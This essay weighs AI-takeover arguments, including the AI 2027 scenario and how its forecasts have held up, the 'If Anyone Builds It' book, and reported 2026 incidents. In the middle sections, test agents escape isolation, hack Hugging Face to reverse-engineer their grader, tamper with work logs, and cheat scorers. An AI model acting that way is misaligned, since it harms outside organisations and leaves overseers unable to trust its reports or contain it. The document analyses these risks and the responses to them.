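In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal criticised the model behind the March 2027 date. In one version of it, each doubling of the length of task AI can do takes 10 per cent less time than the last, so infinitely many doublings fit into ten times the length of the first. This means the starting point hardly matters. If AI can do 15-minute tasks at the start and the first doubling takes 4.5 months, it reaches tasks of one working month (167 hours) in about 28 months. If it can do only 15-second tasks at the start, it takes about 36 months. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the assumption that doublings speed up, which may be true but needs its own evidence. In July the group revised its forecast and moved its median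 date for a superhuman programmer back by a year and a half.

The title also misled people about when the group expected AGI. When the group published the scenario, it considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but its median dates were later. Someone can give 2027 a 20 per cent chance, more than any other year, and still think AGI will probably arrive after 2029. The group added a note about this to the website in November 2025.

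### The record so far

In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the first part of the scenario with what had happened. They found that the predicted quantities were changing at about 65 per cent of the forecast pace and that most other predictions were on schedule. The group later raised the figure to about 75 per cent, and in August 2026 it gave a range of 70 to 90 per cent.

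The results varied widely. The group had expected a score of 85 per cent by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, but the best model scored 74.5. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. The race was also closer than in the scenario, where OpenBrain leads by three to nine months. Lifland and Kokotajlo put the real gap between the top American companies at no more than two months. In January 2026 the group published a variant, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, in which two rivals are only a month behind OpenBrain.

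The group is grading its own predictions, so its choices of method matter. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75 per cent instead of the headline 65, because nearly half of them are about computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. METR's time horizons grew at 104 per cent of the expected pace when measured against the group's forecasting model, but at 66 per cent when measured against the graph it originally published, which contained an error. The group disclosed all of this and used the lower overall figure as its headline, so it doesn't seem to have favoured itself.

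One of the lowest scores, 17 per cent, was for uplift, which is how much AI speeds up AI research. One of the graders, commenting on an outside assessment at Second Thoughts, said the score mostly reflected a revised estimate of how much AI had been helping at the start. The AI Futures Project says its original estimate was too high because METR had not yet published an experiment in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. This is a serious error for the takeover story because uplift drives everything that happens in 2027.

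Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* points out that people can expect the same benchmark scores and still disagree about when human-level AI will arrive, because they disagree about what the scores mean. A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* objected that nobody can grade a claim that a model is aligned until something goes badly wrong. *My AI Predictions for 2027* gives another critic's rival forecasts, including that AI will still not be meaningfully improving itself at the end of that year.

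If the scenario ran at 70 to 90 per cent of its original speed, superintelligence would arrive between spring 2028 and early 2029 instead of in December 2027. But the grades for 2025 mostly measure whether existing trends continued, so someone who expected steady progress and no intelligence explosion could have scored similarly. The disputed part of the forecast, in which AI speeds up AI research, falls mainly in 2027.

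### A book about a conditional

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques", everyone on Earth will die. They don't predict when someone will build one.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that engineers grow an AI model more than they build it, so nobody can read its aims in the numbers that training produces, or write new ones in. Many different aims would produce the same good behaviour during training, so the model may end up with any of them. The book compares this to evolution, which shaped people to seek energy-rich food. People later invented sucralose, a sweetener that provides the taste without the energy. In the same way, an AI trained to please people might come to want something that only resembles pleasing them, and might find that it can get more of it without people.

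Yudkowsky and Soares then argue that a superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity, although nobody can say how. They compare this to a novice playing chess against the best program, who cannot predict its moves but can predict that it will win. They also think people will get only one attempt, because methods that worked on weaker AI may fail on the first one strong enough to kill everyone, and nobody would be left to learn from the mistake.

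The middle of the book tells the story of Sable, an AI that a fictional company sets to work on famous mathematical problems. Sable steals a copy of itself, gathers money and human helpers, and eventually releases a virus that makes people desperate for the cures only AI can find. Yudkowsky and Soares present the story as an illustration and expect reality to go differently.

The book and *AI 2027* describe much the same mechanism. Sable, like Agent-4, thinks in a form that people cannot read and has to make sure that a more intelligent successor would share its aims. The two differ on speed, because *AI 2027* depends on AI research accelerating sharply within a year, whereas the book's argument is meant to hold whether superintelligence takes months or decades. They differ even more on certainty. Kokotajlo told the *New York Times* in 2024 that he saw a 70 per cent chance of AI destroying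 or catastrophically harming humanity, but his scenario has an ending in which people survive, while in the book they survive only by not building superintelligence.

### Why a detailed story feels likely

Adding a detail to a prediction can never make it more probable, because whenever the detailed version comes true, the plain version does too. People often think it does, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated it with professional forecasters in 1982. They asked one group how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in 1983, and another how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the United States and the Soviet Union would then break off relations. The typical answers were 0.14 per cent for the plain prediction and 0.47 per cent for the detailed one. The invasion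 supplied a reason for the break, which made it easier to imagine.

*AI 2027* could easily have the same effect. Suppose a reader puts the chance of an AI takeover by any route at 20 per cent. If half of those cases involve a race with China, the chance of a takeover that involves such a race is 10 per cent. If a stolen model matters in a fifth of those, the chance falls to 2 per cent, and three more details with a one-in-three chance each bring it below one in a thousand. A reader who finishes the scenario thinking that events will probably follow its plot is mistaken, and so is one who rejects the takeover story because the plot is so unlikely, since the chance of a takeover by any route is still 20 per cent.

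Lifland accepts the trade-off in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), saying that vague claims are more likely to be true but that working through a specific case in detail is valuable even if that case is improbable. This is a good defence of writing scenarios, but people who hear about them second-hand can still be misled. When Douthat (2025) interviewed Kokotajlo for the *New York Times* in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, the summary above the transcript gave the forecast for 2027 as "Total A.I. Domination", which leaves out the slowdown ending.

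### Evolution and the training of present systems

Several reviewers complained that the book relies on analogies. The philosopher William MacAskill objected to the comparison with evolution, because people can choose what to train an AI on and test the result, while evolution had no plan. He also thought the book moved too quickly from imperfect aims to catastrophic ones. The chess comparison also has a gap, because both players start with the same pieces, whereas an AI on a company's servers starts with almost none. No program could win with only a king, so the AI would first have to gain pieces, for example by persuading people to hand them over, as Agent-5 does.

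Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that their argument holds without the analogies, which only illustrate it. The argument is that training selects for an AI's behaviour but does not determine the aims behind it. This is sound, and it shows that an AI's makers cannot be sure of its aims. But the book's title depends on the much stronger claim that those aims will almost certainly be deadly.

Critics also think the book gives too little weight to how companies train current AI systems. The AI researcher Quintin Pope argued in 2023 that evolution could adjust only genes, not what a brain learns in a lifetime, whereas training adjusts the AI's network directly. The humanlike habits of language models also suggest that their aims may be more human than the book predicts. Soares has answered that some chatbots encourage users' delusions even though they can explain why this is wrong.

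*AI 2027* has a better answer, because it describes how later training might undo human-like training. OpenBrain first trains Agent-3 to be helpful, harmless and honest, and this works. Long training on difficult tasks then distorts these traits, for instance by teaching Agent-3 that lying is acceptable if it gets the job done. Kokotajlo and colleagues cite a real case in which an OpenAI model cheated the system that graded it and wrote "let's hack" in its reasoning. Researchers can test this account by checking whether models become less honest as companies train them longer on such tasks. So far, there is much stronger evidence that models cheat on particular tasks than that they have secret long-term aims like Agent-4's.

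### Readers in government and a call for a ban

More than a million people read *AI 2027* in its first few weeks, according to Rodriguez. Its best-documented reader in government is US Vice President JD Vance, who told Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read it. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI if it became dangerous, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause. The same reasoning leads OpenBrain's committee to disaster in the scenario's race ending.

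The book became a *New York Times* bestseller, and several former officials endorsed it, including Ben Bernanke, who once chaired the Federal Reserve. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre, recommended it but said he doubted AI was on course to cause extinction.

Both groups want governments to act together, but they ask for different things. In an interview with the Carnegie Endowment, Soares discussed how the United States, China and other countries should band together to stop superintelligence. The AI Futures Project made no recommendations at first, but in July 2026 it proposed an international deal to delay superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. Kokotajlo told Axios that it was still good to recommend the right policy, even to an audience that probably wouldn't listen.

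On 22 October 2025, five weeks after the book appeared, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Tens of thousands of people signed within days. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but also Prince Harry, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who had signed the extinction statement of 2023, did not sign this one.

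Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, dismissed the statement as too vague to turn into policy. He had a point, because acting after a superintelligence exists would be too late, so a ban has to apply to something inspectors can measure beforehand. Yudkowsky and Soares would require international monitoring of anyone who owns more than about eight of the best AI chips of 2024. That rule is clear enough to enforce, but it would cover many university laboratories as well as OpenAI, and Bannon, Rice and Prince Harry would be much less likely to all sign it.

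## The public alarm of 2026

In *AI 2027*, the public learns from a memo leaked in October 2027 that an AI may be working against its makers. In July and August 2026, more than a year before the date of that fictional leak, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that AI models under test had got past the security of outside organisations.

### The July break-ins

Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skill found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible.

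Anthropic then reported that three of its models had hacked into three organisations during tests, and Meta disclosed a similar case in early August. The New Indian Express notes that people had disabled some of the models' safeguards in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. According to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, OpenAI did so to measure the limits of its models' abilities. The models were therefore less restrained than the ones customers use, but OpenAI had been relying on the isolation to contain them.

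In late July, staff at the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,386 signatures. They wrote that their employers believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than people can understand or control it. These are the second and third steps of the takeover story, described by people whose work would bring them about. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research, because no company or country wants to slow down alone. They did not ask for a pause, as the Future of Life Institute had in 2023. One signatory wrote about capturing the benefits of "the coming intelligence explosion", treating a disputed prediction as settled.

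### Why the agents did it

OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), drew on about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' written reasoning, and on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other.

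Many of the agents had received tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they looked for a way to pass anyway. Within hours they could produce the right answers by cheating, but they expected the automatic scorer to reject answers obtained that way. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never set up the check that the agents were trying to get around, so the agents could have submitted their answers without the attack.

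The attack was much closer to Wiener's monkey's paw than to Skynet. The agents pursued a passing score, and the score did not penalise breaking into another company. But they understood their task. Agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack went beyond it, and joined anyway. Rob Bensinger had argued in 2013 that a machine could know what people want without acting on it.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, later described the agents as "a fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group. The press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, includes quotations that support this description, such as "We should obey collective". Another suggests calculation more than devotion: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." An agent that expected to fail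 its own task lost little by ending its run early to gather information for the others. Language models also learn to write from human texts, including stories about uprisings, so a dramatic phrase is weak evidence of what drove an agent's behaviour.

The agents also tried to tamper with the records of their own work, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contain small, obvious tests of one method. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation, reports that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, because they were trying to fool the scorer. This is only partly reassuring, because people would rely on the same records to find out what had happened.

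The investigators had only six days at OpenAI. They had to rely on AI systems, which they describe as often unreliable, for much of the reading, and their data was missing some of the agents' activity. An agent's written reasoning also may not show everything that determined its actions. Their conclusion about the agents' motives is the best available, but it is less certain than the fact that the attack happened.

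### The incident and the five steps

| Step of the takeover story | The July incident |
|---|---|
| AI becomes as good as people at building AI | The agents were hacking, so it gives little evidence either way |
| It improves itself | The investigators reported no attempt to build or train a better model |
| It soon far surpasses people | The agents were numerous and fast, but they misjudged how the test worked |
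| Its aims differ from human ones | The agents knowingly went beyond their task in order to pass a test |
| It takes control and people cannot stop it | The agents got into another company's systems, but the investigators found no bid for lasting control |

The incident is good evidence for part of the fourth step and weak evidence for the rest, but it complicates the second step. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, writes that the agents' projects outlasted individual agents, and that many agents helped make the group more capable even when this did nothing for their own task. The group therefore became better at its work without any change to the models. People became powerful in much the same way, by sharing tools and knowledge, as Chollet pointed out when he argued against an intelligence explosion.

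The last row of the table also needs a qualification, because the investigation covered less than a week of the main attack. Greenblatt notes that the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July. According to Sanders's office, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. Most of the activity had died down by then, after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. Wiener had warned about this kind of late discovery in 1960.

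In Cotra's personal view, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating known six months earlier. She expects that within another six months, agents will probably be able to maintain a hidden presence inside an AI company. They could draw newer models into the group and weaken the company's monitoring. Meanwhile, the company would hand them more of its work, and governments might come to depend on the same systems. Agent-4 follows a similar plan in *AI 2027*.

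Her 50 per cent figure describes how far the agents' behaviour has moved in scale, cooperation, ambition and deception, not the chance of a takeover. The remaining distance includes the parts of the story with the least evidence, such as agents that hide from people for months and then gain power over governments. Cotra says that these agents were not trying very hard to be sneaky. One reader of her post thought the system had been trying very hard to complete its task and had found secrecy and communication useful. That may well be right, but Russell and Bostrom also expect a dangerous AI to behave this way.

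The International AI Safety Report 2026, which more than 100 independent experts helped write, appeared in February. According to The New Indian Express, the report describes early signs of some abilities an AI would need to escape human control, but not at levels that would make escape possible, and calls the likelihood, nature and timing of the danger "unusually ambiguous". Al Bayan lists some trends behind that judgement: AI agents could work alone for longer, and models had become better at noticing when they were being tested, exploiting loopholes in the tests and concealing some of what they did.

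The July agents exploited loopholes and tried to hide it, so the experts were watching the right abilities. The incident does not overturn their judgement, because breaking into a company for a few days is much easier than staying out of everyone's control. But that judgement applied to the models of early 2026, and the incident is a good reason to repeat the assessment with newer ones.

### A resignation and an essay

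The break-ins alarmed people who follow AI, but a much larger public took notice on 8 September, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked before, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts had more than 170 million views by 14 September, according to The Straits Times' *Are we losing control of AI?*.

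Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, supported him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Al Bayan reports that he also said Anthropic had no plan for controlling an AI more intelligent than people and was not clearly on the way to having one. The newspaper compares him to a firefighter who has no hose but insists on staying in a building that may burn.

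Joe Benton, who had worked on safety at Anthropic, offered a reason people like Hubinger stay. In a post quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to slow down* (2026), he wrote that many safety researchers feel their companies are "trapped in a race". If they stop, less conscientious people will take their place, and if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm.

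The Straits Times cites estimates from two other people in the industry. Elon Musk puts the chance of humanity being destroyed at up to 20 per cent, and Amodei puts the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 per cent. These figures cannot be compared directly, because things could go really badly without everyone dying. All these estimates are better evidence of how worried these people are than of how likely extinction is. Al Bayan points out that nobody has published a method for any of them. A risk of 10 per cent over ten years is about 1 per cent a year, and there is no record of past superintelligences to show whether the true figure is a tenth of that or ten times as much.

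On 12 September, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Financial Express' *'We must slow the pace'* (2026) summarises his two reasons. AI had begun to help build better AI across the industry, including at Anthropic, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of badly aligned agents might do. He feared that in six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a "persistent botnet", a network of hijacked computers. Many outlets led with that warning, including Tom's Guide in *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet*.

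Taking over the internet would be a disaster, but it would not amount to an AI takeover as long as people could eventually regain control of the hijacked machines or replace them. Amodei estimated the damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and expected it to grow as AI became more powerful.

Amodei's plan had three parts. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, American companies would coordinate on safety standards, and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first part, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Amodei thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. But according to The Straits Times, he also wanted democracies to keep as large a lead in AI as possible. A slowdown in the United States would shrink that lead unless China slowed down too, so the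 plan depends heavily on an agreement with China, the part Amodei controls least.

### "Super intelligence" in Washington

On 14 September President Trump rejected new limits on AI. He blamed the growing concern about advanced models on a "SICK conspiracy" and said only China was happy about it. Two days later the *Guardian* reported that Vice President JD Vance had dismissed calls for regulation with a remark about "building Frankenstein". In Mary Shelley's novel, Frankenstein is the scientist who makes the creature and then runs away from it.

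Trump nevertheless adopted the story's central word when he proposed, at the United Nations on 22 September, renaming artificial intelligence "super intelligence". *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) quotes his conclusion that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins". A week later he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. These are general corporate measures that would suit a bank equally well.

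In this official usage, "super intelligence" means AI in general, including the chatbots people already use. Bostrom used the word for a machine that does not yet exist, so a voter who hears that a company has signed an accord on super intelligence may wrongly conclude that the company has built such a machine. Trump also assumes that a group of people will win, whereas in the takeover story the machine wins, whichever country built it.

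Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Congressman Greg Casar of Texas use "superintelligence" in a sense closer to Bostrom's. On 3 September they announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and to pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set safety rules. The full text was not yet public that day, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, gives two definitions of superintelligence, and an AI would only have to meet one of them to count.

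Under the first, a superintelligence is an AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. This is closer to the usual meaning of AGI. A court would have to decide what counts as a broad range, but the definition might even cover existing models, since GPT-5 already matched a well-educated adult in mathematics, reading and writing.

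The second definition covers any AI able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing or undermining the US government. It avoids Kevin Kelly's objection because it specifies a particular ability and does not require anyone to rank minds. But an inspector cannot safely test for that ability, and an AI with the ability might hide it. The new agency would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, which it could do only if it found the AI before the AI used its abilities.

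Companies that break the law would face dissolution, and individuals up to 20 years in prison, as for illegal work on nuclear weapons. Al Bayan wrote that once a legislator puts such a definition into a draft law, the matter is no longer science fiction. It has certainly entered politics, but banning a technology does not show that anyone can build it.

Two members of the House, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, had proposed a more modest bill on 23 July. It would require the makers of advanced AI to be able to switch it off and let the government order them to do so. Al Bayan points out, as Wiener did, that a switch is not enough if nobody knows when to press it. The July incident supports this point. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by also requiring companies to monitor their agents continuously and report break-ins within hours.

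### Whose expertise people believe

In *Prospect*, the science writer Philip Ball criticises the media coverage. He finds it odd that a junior researcher's resignation set off a panic when Bostrom, Hawking and others had been saying the same things for years. He thinks journalists assumed that the people who make a technology know best what it will do. When Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* on 9 September that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", the presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god." Ball quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who complains that the media believe industry insiders and put critics in a "sceptics box".

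Ball is right that building AI does not make someone an authority on every step of the story. Hubinger's work is relevant to whether an AI's aims will match its makers' intentions. People who study armies and governments also have relevant expertise on whether an AI with bad aims could gain control of them, but few of these people appeared in the news. Still, a claim can be true even if the media believed it for a poor reason. Insiders also see models and incidents first, which matters when the dispute is about what AI can already do.

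Hinton's reply on *Newsnight* does not answer Ball's objection, because it is another expert's opinion. Max Tegmark has a better answer to the complaint that the warnings are old. He told CBS News that the difference now is how close the machines are. That claim can be tested against what AI systems do, and the July incident is evidence for it. Hawking had no comparable evidence to cite in 2014.

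Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training language models on human ratings, gave a lecture in November. 24 Chasa's *Как изкуственият интелект ще унищожи света*, a Bulgarian newspaper's retelling of a *Daily Mail* article, reports that he called the risk of an AI apocalypse "extremely high" and saw a danger that AI agents would try to take over the world within three years. This warning is more specific than most, but it concerns only an attempt, and people might well defeat the first one.

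The *Daily Mail* article shows how easily such warnings turn back into fiction. Its journalist asked several AI systems to describe the apocalypse minute by minute. In their scenario, an AI running a data centre has orders to protect confidential data and to keep vital services running, and a fault brings the two into conflict. HAL 9000 has a similar conflict between orders in *2001*. The AI systems had presumably learned from many such stories, so their scenario is weak evidence of what a real AI would do.

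### Metaphors, power and money

Sinha, writing on 28 September, argues that phrases such as "rogue agency" and "sandbox breakouts" (a sandbox is an isolated test environment) present software as a mind with desires, which misdirects public concern and leads to bad laws. He makes the same criticism of "hallucination", the usual word for a chatbot's false statements, because a language model produces true and false sentences by the same process.

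Writing "OpenAI ran a hacking test on a network that was not properly isolated" instead of "the agents escaped" would make it easier to see that the company was responsible. The plainer version is still alarming, because hundreds of programs worked together for days on an attack that nobody had asked for, and the company running them did not notice in time. Sinha's criticism counts against the idea of a machine that longs for freedom, but Wiener's and Russell's arguments do not depend on that idea.

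Yann LeCun worries more about who owns AI than about a takeover. He told TVW, a public affairs channel in Washington state, that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger", because AI will supply so much of what people read and hear. Some people who fear a takeover share this concern. Daniel Kokotajlo warned in September that even if companies learn to control superintelligence, a handful of people will hold more power than anyone in history. The two men differ about remedies. Rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow might slow AI down, as Kokotajlo wants, but also produce the concentration that LeCun fears.

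This is one reason critics suspect a commercial motive. Warnings about an all-powerful AI advertise the product, present the company as its most responsible guardian, and may bring regulation that keeps smaller competitors out. The timing was especially awkward for Anthropic, which, according to 24 Chasa, listed its shares in November.

The suspicion is more convincing for companies than for individuals. Coxon gave up some of his Anthropic shares by leaving before they vested. A warning can also be both sincere and profitable, so it is more useful to ask what a company gives up as a result. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, after another model got unauthorised access to the internet. It says the pause had a "real competitive cost", though outsiders cannot easily check how large that cost was.

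The journalist Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, rejects the fourth step of the story. He believes that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity's existence would also be intelligent enough to value it, and that people would have other powerful AIs on their side. He worries more about people who use AI to harm others. His second argument has some force if the AIs on both sides are about equally capable. The weakness of the first is that intelligence does not guarantee good values, as Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds. The July agents are a small example, since they recognised that the attack was out of bounds and still went ahead.

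### Speed limits and intelligence limits

In November Alexandr Wang of Meta also warned in a post about losing control of a superintelligence. He wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and that the industry would probably have to change course. Common Dreams quotes the Berkeley statistician Will Fithian, who noted that Wang did not offer to slow down Meta's own work or ask the government to step in. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein denied that superintelligence was coming at all. She sees the danger in "technofascists", the people who control the software.

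Amodei and Altman both published new essays on 30 November. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, remarked of Altman, "If only there was someone who could do something about it." The joke is fair, but a company that slows down alone mostly loses business to its rivals. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI asked for common standards so that companies that spend longer on safety do not lose out.

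Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. The company would also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model in research to improve AI. In a passage quoted in *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026), Amodei says this wait prevents the tightest form of recursive self-improvement, in which a new model immediately starts work on the next one.

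By itself, the wait would do little to slow an intelligence explosion. Even if everything else took no time, a 14-day wait would allow 26 new models a year. If each were 1.5 times as capable as the last, as in the worked example on Good's argument, capability would grow about 38,000-fold in that year. Training a large model currently takes far longer than two weeks, so the wait adds only a little to each cycle. It mainly gives people time to examine a new model before it influences the next, which helps if the model has faults that two weeks of testing can reveal.

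Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed a limit on intelligence instead of speed. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that they want evolving limits on how smart a superintelligence may become relative to people, because people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if they cannot understand it. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold. OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds on perplexity along with other tests, and calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ.

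Such a limit needs a measure of how far AI is ahead of people, and perplexity is a poor one. A threshold based on perplexity alone would have missed most of the progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, because the two models scored about the same. Perplexity also doesn't show how a model's overall abilities compare with people's. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that even fairly small language models were better than people at predicting the next word, though they could barely do arithmetic.
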